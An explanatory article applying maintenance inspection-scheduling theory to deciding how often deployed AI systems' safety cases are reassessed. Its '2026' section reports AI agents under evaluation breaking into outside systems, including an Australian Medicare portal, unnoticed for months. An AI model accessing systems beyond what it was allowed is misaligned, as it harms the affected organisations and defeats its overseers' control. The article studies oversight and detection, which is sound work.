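# Inspection scheduling and condition-based maintenance theory applied to the reassessment of AI systems

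## What do maintenance engineers mean by inspection, and what is its counterpart for AI?

Inspection scheduling is a branch of reliability engineering, the study of how equipment fails and how to keep it working. Its central question is how often to check machines for faults that stay hidden until someone looks. Reliability engineers have worked on that question since the 1960s and have formulas for it. Companies that build AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, face a similar question about how soon to reassess a system that has passed a safety assessment and gone into use.

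### The standby generator

Nakagawa's chapter *Inspection Policies* (2005), in his textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, begins with a standby generator. Hospitals and nuclear plants keep one in case the mains supply fails, so it is idle nearly all the time. If a part seizes in March and the mains fail in June, the generator will have been useless for three months with no visible change in the building.

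Engineers call this a hidden failure, meaning one that only an inspection reveals. Reliabilityweb, a trade site for maintenance staff, gives a boiler's safety valve as another example. As long as the pressure stays in its normal range, nobody learns whether the valve would open. The time between the failure and its discovery, called the undetected time, can be long. According to RadWaste Monitor's *NRC Issues White Finding at Diablo Canyon*, staff at the Californian nuclear plant found during a scheduled test in May that one of Unit 2's emergency cooling systems did not work, and the fault may have existed since October 2014. If so, it had gone unnoticed for at least seven months. A backup system was available throughout, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated the finding as of low to moderate safety significance.

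An inspection is a check that reveals whether a system has a fault. For standby equipment this usually means switching it on. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, counts 105,430 occasions between 1998 and 2022 on which an emergency generator at a US nuclear plant had to start, and 282 on which it failed to, or about one in 374. Tests typically make up over 95 percent of these occasions. The report lists 597 real calls since 2003, or roughly one every eight years for each of the fleet's 234 generators. A plant that relied on real power losses to reveal a faulty generator could therefore go years without discovering the fault, and would discover it only when it needed the generator.

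How fast faults arrive is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a system fails now, given that it has not failed yet. If F(t) is the probability that the failure has happened by time t, and f(t) is the corresponding density, then

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The condition "has not failed yet" distinguishes the hazard rate from the overall probability of failing at a given age. In Ma's data, generators that had already run for an hour broke down 263 times in 252,074 further hours of running, a hazard rate of about one per thousand running hours. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability of a failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and an old machine that works today is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Wear makes the hazard rate rise with age.

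Most models assume renewal, meaning that repairing or replacing a system after an inspection finds a fault returns it to a known starting state. In Nakagawa's generator model, the machine is as good as new after every repair and every passed check, and the time to the next check is counted again from zero. This assumption is reasonable after a repair if the work is good enough. But a check undoes no wear, so a machine that passes one is as good as new only if its hazard rate is constant, meaning that a working machine's risk of failure does not change with age. Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, adds that a large plant, unlike a single pump or battery, can have many defects at once, and replacing the part that failed leaves the other defects in place.

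### What plays the part of the machine in AI

An assessor can check a deployed AI system's safety argument, which is the stated reasons and evidence for believing that the system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal version, the safety case, for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. A safety case has four components: the objectives, which set the level of safety the developer must show; the arguments that the system meets that level; the evidence for those arguments; and the scope, which is the conditions under which the other three hold.

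Their worked sketch shows what can go wrong. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system is unable to do serious harm even if it tries, because it falls short of certain capability "red lines". The scope covers access by anyone with a free online account and lists assumptions about how far the system might improve after release.

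Suppose that, eight months after release, outside programmers build better scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. With this scaffolding, the system crosses one of the red lines. A claim in the developer's safety argument is now false, even though the developer has not changed the model. The break occurs when the claim becomes false, and the time from then until someone notices is undetected time in the engineers' sense. The inspection that ends it is a reassessment, which repeats some or all of the work on which the system was approved.

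A broken backup generator harms nobody until the mains power fails. Similarly, a false claim that an AI system lacks a capability does no harm until someone uses that capability. The table matches maintenance terms with their AI counterparts and marks the doubtful matches.

| Maintenance | AI | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Deployed AI system, with its safeguards and its permitted uses | Doubtful: software does not wear out |
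| Fault | Broken claim in the safety argument | Doubtful: a claim can break because the world changed while the system stayed the same |
| Failure when the equipment is needed | Harm to users or to others | Doubtful: power cuts do not seek out dead generators, but people may seek out weak safeguards |
| Inspection | Reassessment | Good in purpose; how much a reassessment catches is a separate matter |
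| Repair | Mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | Doubtful: a restriction changes the use and may leave the fault in place |

The comparison in the second row is also imperfect because a generator normally enters service after somebody has seen it run, whereas a safety argument can contain a claim that was false on the day of approval. Buhl and colleagues report that some critics say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. For scheduling, a claim that was false at approval is a break at time zero, so undetected time starts on the first day of deployment. These doubts affect which formulas carry over, but both cases still involve a harmful state that stays hidden until someone makes the effort to inspect.

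### Four grounds for inspecting

Something has to prompt the next inspection. It can be a calendar date, a usage clock, a measured condition or an event.

The simplest trigger for an inspection is a date. NRC's *Diesel Reliability* describes an interim programme that would have had nuclear plants test their emergency generators at least once a month, regardless of what had happened since the last test. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues comes close to setting a date for AI. Its scope includes an allowance for the gains that one year of better prompting and scaffolding should bring, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once the system has used up that allowance. If progress runs as expected, the system is reassessed every year. A sudden advance could use up the allowance in a month, but a schedule based only on dates would not bring the reassessment forward.

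A usage clock measures exposure, such as an aircraft's flight hours, instead of days. Nakagawa mentions missiles, which spend most of their lives in storage but contain parts that must be replaced once their total operating time during checks passes a set limit, so each check uses up a little of their life. For AI, the same sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires a new case when further training has used more than 10 percent of the computation that went into the original training run. Their hypothetical model took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, so the limit is 10^25 more. This clock never advances for a model that nobody trains further, even if its number of users grows a hundredfold.

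Machines often give signs before they fail, and Wang lists excessive vibration, unusual noise, heat, surface staining and smell among them. Under a condition-based schedule, engineers act when a measured signal passes a set value, called the control limit. An AI developer could do something similar with the monitoring in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, where an AI assistant watches activity on the system and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The developer would reassess the system if the weekly number of flags rose past a limit. This limit is a hypothetical addition to the sketch, which includes only the monitor.

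An event trigger is a known occurrence that calls for an assessment. Under the interim programme for diesel generators, which also required monthly tests, two or more failures in a generator's last 20 demands led to more frequent tests. How often chance failures would set off this trigger depends on the generator's reliability. A generator that fails once in 374 starts, the average in Ma's count, would fail at least twice in 20 demands only about once in 760 such runs, so false alarms would be rare. A generator with a reliability of 0.95 per demand, the lowest that the requalification tests on the NRC page were supposed to pass, would set off the trigger in about 26 percent of runs. For an AI system, the obvious events are an incident, the release of a new version, or the publication of a method that defeats the system's safeguards. Such events are easy to watch for, but they don't reveal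 breaks that nobody has heard of, which is why the generators were also tested monthly.

### A short history

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan set out the basic mathematics in 1963. They assigned a cost to each check and to each hour between a failure and its discovery, then chose the checking times that minimised the expected total. Their schedule was laborious to compute before powerful computers became common, so others looked for approximations. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) treated checks as so frequent that they form a continuous stream, and Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection Policies*, compared three approximations, one of them their own, with the 1963 optimum. Christer began a different line of work in 1976, when he wrote about building maintenance and introduced the delay time, the random period between the moment a defect could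 first be found and the failure it causes. Christer and Waller published the first industrial application in 1984. Wang distinguishes the two traditions by what inspection can find. In the model of Barlow and Proschan, the failure stays hidden until the next check, as it might with a fire extinguisher. In Christer's, the failure is obvious at once, and inspection can catch the defect that comes before it. Meanwhile, the case for fixed overhaul dates had weakened. Nowlan and Heap, quoted by the WBDG (the Whole Building Design Guide, an online reference for the building industry), concluded that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the age. As sensors spread, engineers could monitor a running machine's vibration and temperature and decide on maintenance accordingly. Reliability-centred maintenance, a method for choosing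 among maintenance tasks, now uses both fixed overhauls and condition monitoring. It also has a separate category, which the WBDG calls failure-finding, for tasks that detect hidden functions that have already failed without warning.

### The problem common to all of them

Inspecting costs money and can take equipment out of service, but not inspecting lets risk build up undetected. Ma reports that, on average across the industry, an emergency generator is out of service for testing or maintenance about 1.5 percent of the time, or some five and a half days a year, during which the plant has to rely on its other generators. Reassessing an AI system takes up the time of scarce specialists, and a developer may have to delay an update while they work.

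Nakagawa gives two goals for scheduling the generator's checks, and they can lead to different intervals. One is to choose the interval with the lowest expected cost, counting checks, repairs and the loss if the generator is dead when the mains fail. The other is to set a ceiling on the probability that it is dead at that moment and choose the longest interval that stays under it. Only the first requires a price for the harm, but the second still requires someone to decide how high a probability is tolerable, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch with a figure of one in ten million per year.

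To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that one assessment of an AI system costs $400,000, that a claim in its safety argument breaks on average once in two years, and that an unnoticed break costs $20 million a year. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 0.5 per year, and the chance of a break within the first year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. An unnoticed break costs as much as an assessment after only 7.3 days, but assessing every week would cost $20.8 million a year, more than a break that goes unnoticed for the whole year. The cheapest interval is somewhere between a week and never, and with a constant hazard rate those three figures are enough to calculate it.

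## How far apart should checks be when a failure stays hidden?

If checks are equally spaced and the hazard rate is constant, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's model reduces to a one-line formula.

### The periodic model

Let c be the cost of one assessment, λ the number of failures per year, L the loss per year from an undetected failure, and T the interval between assessments in years. Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* sets out the standard assumptions. The next check finds any failure present, repair follows immediately, and both the check and the repair take no time. The loss starts at the moment of failure, without a warning period, and grows in proportion to how long the failure goes undetected. Later sections cover assessments that miss faults and hazard rates that change, as happens in practice.

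The textbook also includes a cost for replacing the failed unit. Units fail at nearly the same rate however often they are inspected, so this cost adds roughly the same amount to every schedule and hardly affects the choice between them.

A developer who assesses a system every T years does so 1/T times a year, at a yearly cost of c/T. A break can happen at any point between two assessments. If T is short compared with the average time between breaks, a break is about as likely early in the interval as late, so on average it happens in the middle, and the mean undetected time is T/2. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* reaches the same result by treating the failure probability F(t) as a straight line from one check to the next. With λ breaks a year, each costing L × T/2, the yearly loss is λLT/2. The total is

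C(T) = c/T + λLT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The minimum is where the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

T* = √(2c/(λL)).

At T* the two terms are equal, and together they come to √(2cλL).

Rearranging the formula gives c = λLT²/2 at the best interval. The right-hand side is the expected loss over one interval, because the chance of a break is about λT and a break causes an average loss of LT/2. The next assessment is therefore due when the expected loss since the last one reaches the cost of an assessment.

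In the running example, whose figures are invented, an assessment costs $400,000 (c), breaks occur at a rate of 0.5 a year (λ), and an unnoticed break costs $20 million a year (L). This makes 2c/(λL) equal to 0.08, and the best interval is its square root, 0.283 years, or about 3.4 months. The yearly cost is then about $2.83 million, split evenly between assessments and unnoticed breaks. An unnoticed break costs as much as an assessment after 7.3 days, but the best interval is fourteen times as long because the chance of a break within 3.4 months is only 13 percent.

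### How small λT has to be

The formula for C(T) is an approximation, and it is good when λT, the expected number of breaks per interval, is well below one. It adds up losses as if every break did separate damage. But once a claim is false, it cannot become false again before someone repairs it, so over a long interval the formula overstates the loss. A system that starts an interval in good order will on average stay that way for (1 − e^(−λT))/λ of it. Counting only the rest as undetected time gives the exact yearly cost:

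C(T) = c/T + L[1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)].

The table compares the two for the running example. All its figures are in millions of dollars a year and are based on the invented inputs.

| Interval | Assessments | Unnoticed breaks, approximate | Total, approximate | Total, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.80 | 0.42 | 5.22 | 5.21 |
| 1.7 months | 2.83 | 0.71 | 3.54 | 3.52 |
| 3.4 months | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
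| 6.8 months | 0.71 | 2.83 | 3.54 | 3.29 |
| 12 months | 0.40 | 5.00 | 5.40 | 4.66 |

The approximation is about 2 percent too high at 3.4 months, where λT is 0.14, and 16 percent too high at a year, where λT is 0.5. If nobody ever assessed the system, the approximate loss would grow without limit, but the true loss could not exceed L, the invented $20 million a year.

Minimising the exact yearly cost barely changes the best interval, giving 108 days in the invented example against 103 from the square-root formula. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* instead minimises the expected cost up to the discovery and replacement of the first failure, which gives 101 days with the same inputs. Nobody would know the inputs closely enough for a week's difference to matter, so the square-root formula is good enough here.

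### The square-root rule

The best interval, T*, depends on a square root, so it changes proportionally less than its inputs. If the invented assessment cost rises fourfold, to $1.6 million, the interval and the lowest possible yearly cost only double, to 6.8 months and $5.66 million. A fourfold rise in λ or L halves the interval.

The rule can also be used to estimate how much cheaper assessments would save. Suppose that automated tests cut the invented price of an assessment a hundredfold, to $4,000, and found breaks just as well. The developer would then assess ten times as often, about every ten days, and spend a tenth as much on assessments. The yearly total would fall from $2.83 million to $283,000. The saving would be smaller if the automated tests missed breaks that the expensive assessments catch.

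A check can also cost far more than in the example. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has put its spending on one review of past agent activity, covering about 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day. Ten days at that rate would cost $5 million. If that figure replaces the invented $400,000 and the other two invented figures stay the same, the formula gives an interval of one year. At that interval λT is 0.5, and the exact yearly-cost calculation gives 14.6 months instead. OpenAI is paying to search a backlog, so its spending is weak evidence of what a routine reassessment would cost, but it shows that looking for hidden incidents can be expensive.

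The best checking interval responds even more weakly to the loss from a failure when the equipment's hazard rate rises after each check. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, calculated the best interval for a standby generator that lasts 2,000 hours on average. A check costs $3, a repair costs $30, and the mains fail six times a year. When the loss from a dead generator rises from $150 to $350, the best interval drops from 439 hours to 330, a cut of 25 percent. The square-root rule predicts a cut of 35 percent. In Nakagawa's example, a newly checked generator is unlikely to fail soon, so the expected loss builds up slowly at first, and the best interval shrinks roughly with the cube root of the loss from a dead generator.

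### The flat optimum

How much does it cost to get the interval wrong? At T* the two terms of C(T) are equal, each half of the minimum. An interval r times as long divides the first term by r and multiplies the second by r, so the yearly cost is

(r + 1/r)/2

times the minimum. Doubling the interval gives 1.25, an extra 25 percent, and so does halving it. An interval 20 percent too long adds less than 2 percent. In the invented example, every interval between about 2.2 and 5.3 months costs within 10 percent of the minimum. Whether the assessment takes place in March or in April is therefore a matter for whoever runs the calendar.

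λ and L enter the formula only as a product, so only the product has to be estimated. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of k, the interval is wrong by a factor of √k. The effect on yearly cost is smaller still, because cost changes slowly near the optimum. An estimate off by a factor of two adds 6 percent to the yearly cost, and one off by a factor of four adds 25 percent.

That tolerance has limits. An error of a factor of ten in either λ or L alone adds 74 percent to the minimum cost. If an AI developer underestimates both by a factor of ten, the interval is ten times too long and the approximate cost is five times the minimum. (Underestimating one and overestimating the other by the same factor would cancel.) Errors of that size are quite possible, because there are few recorded breaks and no agreed way to put a price on harm.

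The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating the harm costs more than overestimating it by the same factor. If L is really $80 million a year, four times the estimate, the invented 3.4-month schedule costs $7.07 million a year, which is $1.41 million more than the best schedule for that loss. If L is really $5 million, a quarter of the estimate, the same schedule costs only $0.35 million a year more than the best one. Both errors raise the cost 25 percent above that of the best schedule, but the extra cost in dollars is four times as large when the harm is underestimated.

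So a developer who is unsure about L should use its average, which is usually higher than the middle guess. If $5 million and $80 million are equally likely (both invented), the average is $42.5 million and the best interval is 2.3 months. Staying at 3.4 months would cost only about 7 percent more on average. The correction becomes large when the possible losses include a catastrophe. Suppose the invented example that gave 3.4 months also had a 1 percent chance that an unnoticed break costs $20 billion a year. The average loss would rise to about $220 million, and the best interval would drop to 31 days. With a 0.1 percent chance, the best interval would be 73 days. Nobody has the data to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, yet that guess now affects the interval more than anything the developer knows about ordinary harm.

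When the probability of failure is unknown, checks can be scheduled for the worst case. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution, meaning a schedule whose worst expected cost is as low as possible. Finding this schedule doesn't require knowing when failures are likely, but it does require an estimate of the loss from a hidden failure.

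### Capping the chance of an unnoticed failure

The alternative to minimising cost is to set a ceiling, ε, on the chance of an unnoticed failure. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that a break has happened by the end of an interval is 1 − e^(−λT), so the longest interval allowed is

T = −ln(1 − ε)/λ.

At the invented rate of 0.5 breaks a year, a cap of 5 percent gives 0.103 years, or about 37 days.

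Nakagawa capped a slightly different quantity, the chance that the generator has already failed when the mains power goes out. If power cuts are rare, one is about equally likely at any time between checks, so this chance is the average over the interval, which is roughly half the chance at the end of it. With the same invented rate and the same 5 percent limit, this version allows about 76 days between checks. The interval that a 5 percent limit allows therefore differs by about a factor of two, depending on whether the limit applies to the end of the interval or to the average over it.

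Railway engineers have met the same ambiguity. In *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units*, written for the US Federal Railroad Administration, Mengert, Davin and Weinstock (1996) distinguish the share of units that inspectors find failed from the share that has failed at any given moment. One of their targets is 95 percent confidence that no more than 5 percent of the units in service have failed at any time. Inspectors check every unit once at a trial interval, count the failures, and lengthen or shorten the interval accordingly. In the worked example, a building with 12,000 light bulbs, the interval falls from 12 months to 7.

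The method is meant for populations of more than 100 identical units. An AI developer may have only a handful of deployed systems, each with its own safety argument. Even if the invented rate of one break in two years were right, a developer watching a single system for two years would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no break, and could easily conclude that the rate was much lower.

Setting the interval by a cap requires a more accurate estimate of λ than the cost formula does. Under a cap, the interval is inversely proportional to λ, so an error in λ carries through in full. The cost formula reduces the effect of an error because it takes a square root and because cost changes little near the optimum. If the true rate in the example were one break a year instead of the invented 0.5, a developer checking every 37 days would reach the end of each interval with a nearly 10 percent chance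 of an unnoticed break, about twice the cap.

A cap also does not depend on what an assessment costs. In the invented example, the 37-day schedule costs $4.41 million a year, 56 percent more than the cheapest one. If assessments became a hundred times cheaper, the cap would still allow 37 days, although assessing more often would then cost almost nothing. It makes sense to treat a cap as an upper limit and to assess sooner whenever the cost formula gives a shorter interval.

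### Harm that nobody can price

The cost formula requires a figure for every kind of loss. *Standard model for maintenance interval optimization*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), shows how maintenance engineers calculate one for accidents. They multiply the probability that a component failure affects safety by the cost of the resulting safety event, then add the product to the costs of repair, lost production and damaged material. This is routine for an injury or a wrecked pump, but for an event that kills thousands of people or cannot be reversed, the planner's figure would be arbitrary. The 31-day and 73-day results above show how much the interval between checks would depend on that figure.

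The formula has a second weakness when harm is irreversible. It averages losses over the long run, which assumes that each loss can be made good and the system returned to service. After a catastrophe, there may be no later intervals over which to average the loss.

Pricing can even lead to a policy of no inspection. In Nakagawa's model, when lifetimes are exponential and repair takes no time, checking is worthwhile only if the loss from a failed generator exceeds the cost of a check plus a repair by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of the generator's failure rate to the rate of power cuts. Below that threshold, the cheapest policy is never to inspect. The same happens in the invented AI example if one assessment costs more than L/λ, or $40 million. Never inspecting is reasonable when money can make good the loss, but few regulators would accept it for mass deaths based on a guessed L.

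A cap implies a price without stating it, as defenders of pricing can point out. The 37-day interval is also the cheapest one for a developer who believes that an unnoticed break costs $152 million a year, if the other two invented figures stay the same. Anyone who chooses a 5 percent cap over a 2 percent cap accepts more risk to save money. The implied price is worth calculating because stating it makes that choice easier to challenge. But calculating it doesn't provide a credible L where there is none, and regulators and the public can debate a tolerable probability without one.

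For catastrophic or irreversible harm, a cap is therefore the better starting point, but it has to limit the chance of the harm itself rather than only the chance of an unnoticed break. Assessment does little to reduce the number of breaks, but it shortens the time during which each one can do damage. If a catastrophe happens at a rate of μ per year while a break is unnoticed, its yearly probability is about μ × λT/2.

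The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch has a ceiling of one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose breaks occur at the same invented rate of 0.5 a year, and an unnoticed break carries a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of such an event, which is also an invented figure. The system can then be broken for only one ten-thousandth of the time, which requires a check every three and a half hours. No team of specialists can repeat a full assessment that often. To meet the ceiling, the developer would have to make breaks much rarer, limit what anyone can do with the system while a break is unnoticed, or find breaks by continuous monitoring.

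### Undetected times in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 with enough dates to work out how long each failure had gone unnoticed. Both incidents disproved the claim that AI agents would stay out of other organisations' systems while their developer evaluated them.

In OpenAI's incident, an agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to early on 19 June, Australian time, and reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the breach on 18 June and its discovery on 11 August. Time zones probably account for the one-day difference. By either pair of dates, the breach went undetected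 for 54 days.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took longer to learn of the breach. OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon, 84 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age.

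Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company began a review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. The account gives no day in April, so the longest an incident went undetected was between 85 and 114 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

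In the invented example, a 3.4-month schedule gives a mean undetected time of 52 days, close to OpenAI's 54. The similarity is a coincidence, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its discovery through a fixed schedule. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained access to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same incident. If the Hugging Face incident had happened in October, both undetected times might have been months longer.

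These figures may understate the typical undetected time. They count from the first known incident, but the claim that agents would stay within bounds may have been false before any agent went out of bounds. They also leave out incidents that nobody has found. OpenAI is now reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times. If it finds an incident from the start of that period, that incident will have gone undetected for at least eleven months.

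Later in the year, OpenAI gave a much faster warning. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. One case is too few to show how reliable the monitoring is, and an alarm can respond only to the kinds of behaviour its designers thought of.

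The Medicare dates also put pressure on the model's assumption that repair follows discovery immediately. About 30 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email to the agency. Anthropic took three days to send its notices. If losses continue for a further period d after discovery, the yearly cost becomes

C(T) = c/T + λL(T/2 + d).

The delay adds λLd to the yearly cost and has no effect on T*, so assessing more often does not reduce this cost. In the running example, which uses invented figures, a 30-day delay adds about $820,000 a year. Cutting the delay to two days would save about $770,000 a year, more than half of what the developer spends on assessments at the best interval.

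## What changes if there is a warning period before harm?

In the hidden-failure model of the last section, losses begin as soon as a claim stops being true, and an inspection can only cut them short. Many faults develop more slowly. A bearing may run hot for weeks before it seizes, and a mechanic who notices the heat can replace it before it fails. Christer's delay-time model covers such faults. An inspection can prevent the harm if it takes place after the defect becomes visible and before the failure.

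### The two stages of a fault

Christer divided the history of a fault into two stages. The first runs from the last repair until an inspector could first find the defect. The second, called the delay time, runs from then until the failure. In the basic model, as Wang describes it, defects arise at a constant average rate and each has a random delay time. Every inspection finds all the defects present, and staff repair them immediately. Failures are obvious as soon as they happen.

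The delay time depends on the defect and also on who is looking for it and how. Wang's example is a car exhaust held up by a bracket that is rusting through. Drivers don't normally look under the car, so for them the delay time is practically zero, but a mechanic could have found the rust weeks or months before the exhaust fell. If the bolts had worked loose instead, the driver would have felt the vibration and had days or weeks to react.

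Suppose that inspections are T years apart. Because defects arise at a constant rate, a defect is equally likely to start at any point u between two inspections, and it then has T − u left before the next one. It causes a failure in that time if its delay is shorter than T − u. If F is the distribution of the delay time, the probability of this is F(T − u). Averaging over all starting points gives the share of defects that cause harm before anyone can find them:

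b(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(T − u) du.

Wang derives the expected number of failures between two inspections as the defect rate times the integral of F from 0 to T. Dividing that by the expected number of defects gives the same b(T).

The integral is easy if the delay time is exponential with rate μ, so that its mean is 1/μ and F(h) = 1 − e^(−μh):

b(T) = 1 − (1 − e^(−μT))/(μT).

With a mean delay of six months, μ is 2 per year. If checks are monthly, 8 percent of defects cause harm before a check finds them. The share rises to 21 percent with checks every three months and 57 percent with yearly checks. For short intervals, b(T) is roughly μT/2, or half the ratio of the interval to the mean delay. To keep the share down to 5 percent, checks must be about 19 days apart, or about a tenth of the mean delay.

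### The best interval with a warning period

An assessment still costs the invented $400,000 (c). Suppose also that an AI system develops one defect a year (α), that the mean delay is six months, and that each defect nobody catches in time causes a harm costing $10 million (H). These figures are invented too. The yearly cost is

C(T) = c/T + αHb(T).

The table compares this result with the result when the delay is always exactly six months. Costs are in millions of dollars a year and are based on the invented inputs.

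| Interval | Share causing harm, exponential delay | Yearly cost | Share causing harm, fixed delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 5.6 | 0% | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 21% | 3.7 | 0% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 37% | 4.5 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 57% | 6.1 | 50% | 5.4 |

With the exponential delay, the cheapest interval is 2.8 months, at $3.72 million a year. Without any checks the cost would be $10 million.

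For short intervals, the delay-time model gives nearly the same answer as the hidden-failure model. The harm term is then about αHμT/2, which matches the earlier λLT/2 if a year with an open defect costs Hμ. In the invented example, Hμ is $20 million a year, the same as L in the running example, and the square-root formula gives an interval of 2.4 months. The two models diverge over longer intervals because in the delay-time model a defect can cause only one harm, which everyone sees and which leads to a repair, so the loss per defect never exceeds H.

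### The P–F interval

Maintenance staff mostly work with a simpler version of the idea. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009) defines a potential failure as a measurable symptom that a functional failure is imminent, and a functional failure as the item's failure to do its normal job within specified limits. The time between the two is the P–F interval. In the guide's example of a crack in an aircraft part, the interval runs from when the crack is first detectable to when it is so long that the part can no longer withstand 80 percent of its ultimate design load. The part has not yet broken by then, so the end of the interval is a limit that engineers chose.

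Wang writes that the P–F interval differs from Christer's delay time in two ways. The interval is a constant, and the standard account of it leaves out when the defect first becomes visible.

According to Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination*, the conventional advice is that inspecting at half the P–F interval is usually enough. If the interval is constant, this guarantees two inspections within every warning period, and the first leaves at least half the period for the repair. But if delays are exponentially distributed and the planner uses their mean as the P–F interval, the rule misses 21 percent of defects, whatever the mean. In the invented example, a planner who assumed a fixed six-month delay would expect checks every three months to cost $1.6 million a year but would actually pay $3.7 million.

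Defenders of the rule usually say it was never meant for erratic faults, and Reliabilityweb lists a reasonably consistent P–F interval among the conditions for using such checks. That answer is fair for a crack growing under a known load, but it leaves the planner with no method for faults whose warning period varies.

For dangerous failures, Reliabilityweb recommends a smaller fraction of the interval and takes a formula from a US Navy aviation manual. The number of inspections to fit into one P–F interval is

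n = ln(P)/ln(1 − θ),

where θ is the chance that one inspection finds the defect and P is the acceptable probability of failure. The worked example is a structure held together by 12 bolts. It has a P–F interval of two years, θ is 0.9 and P is one in 100,000. This gives five inspections per interval, or one every 0.4 years. The formula guards only against inspectors missing a defect five times running. If the delay were exponential with a mean of two years, inspections every 0.4 years would let about 9 percent of defects end in collapse, even if no inspector ever missed one. Loosening bolts are probably more regular than that. Still, the answer moves from one in 100,000 to one in eleven on an assumption that the formula leaves out.

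The repair also takes time. *Introduction to the PF interval*, by the maintenance consultancy Assetivity, subtracts the time needed to organise a response from the P–F interval and requires inspections to be no further apart than the time left. It questions whether half the interval is always the right figure. In the delay-time model, if the response is slow, some defects cause harm after an inspector has found them. If the developer in the invented example took 30 days to act on each finding, about as long as OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach, 33 percent of defects would cause harm under three-monthly checks instead of 21 percent, at an extra cost of about $1.2 million a year. The best interval would lengthen from 2.8 to 3.1 months, because each check would prevent less harm.

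### Estimating a period that nobody observes

Nobody records when a defect first became visible, so engineers have to infer the delay time. Christer and Waller asked repair technicians for estimates. After a failure, the technician estimated how long ago an inspection could first have found the defect, and this was the delay time. If an inspection had found the defect, the technician also estimated how much longer the machine could have run before repair became essential, and the delay time was the sum of the two estimates.

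Wang's 1992 thesis, *Modelling Condition Monitoring Inspection Using the Delay-Time Concept*, reports a finding by Christer and Redmond that delay-time estimates are too short when made after failures and too long when made at inspections. A defect with a long delay is more likely to still be present when the inspector arrives, so slow defects are overrepresented at inspections and fast ones among failures.

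Later methods use easier questions. Wang's chapter describes interviews with three to five experts, each of whom judged how likely the delay was to fall in each of at most five ranges. The interviewers avoided the term "delay time" but still had to work through an example first. In a newer approach, the analyst asks only about things that staff can see, such as the average number of failures between inspections and the average number of defects found at each inspection. The analyst uses the answers to estimate a delay distribution and updates it as records accumulate.

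Good records can replace the experts. Suppose an inspection on 1 March finds nothing and the machine fails on 1 May. The defect must have begun after 1 March, so its delay was under two months. If an inspection on 1 May instead finds a defect, the defect began after 1 March and its delay had not yet ended. Wang's thesis gives the probability of each kind of event under assumed distributions of the time until a defect appears and of the delay. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of parameters that maximizes the product of these probabilities over the whole history. Many failures and few defects found at inspections point to short delays. The inspections that produced the records need not have followed a good schedule. *A delay-time model for repairable machinery* (1997) estimates the best interval, and the error in that estimate, from machines whose existing schedule was usually not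 the best.

### The hospital pumps

Wang tried the method on records of infusion pumps, which feed fluids or drugs into patients. Technicians at Hope Hospital in Salford, England, kept a history card for every pump. In the 105 volumetric pumps, the most common fault was in the pressure transducer. Of 100 transducer defects, 80 ended in a breakdown and inspections caught the other 20. In the 35 peristaltic pumps, 36 of 54 battery defects ended in a breakdown, compared with only 4 of 53 door pad defects.

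The fitted delay times were exponential, with means of about 57 days for the transducers and 108 days for the batteries. The fit uses the date of each event. If we assume instead that all inspections were six months apart and that 80 percent of defects still ended in breakdown, the formula for b(T) gives a cruder estimate of only 37 days for the mean transducer delay.

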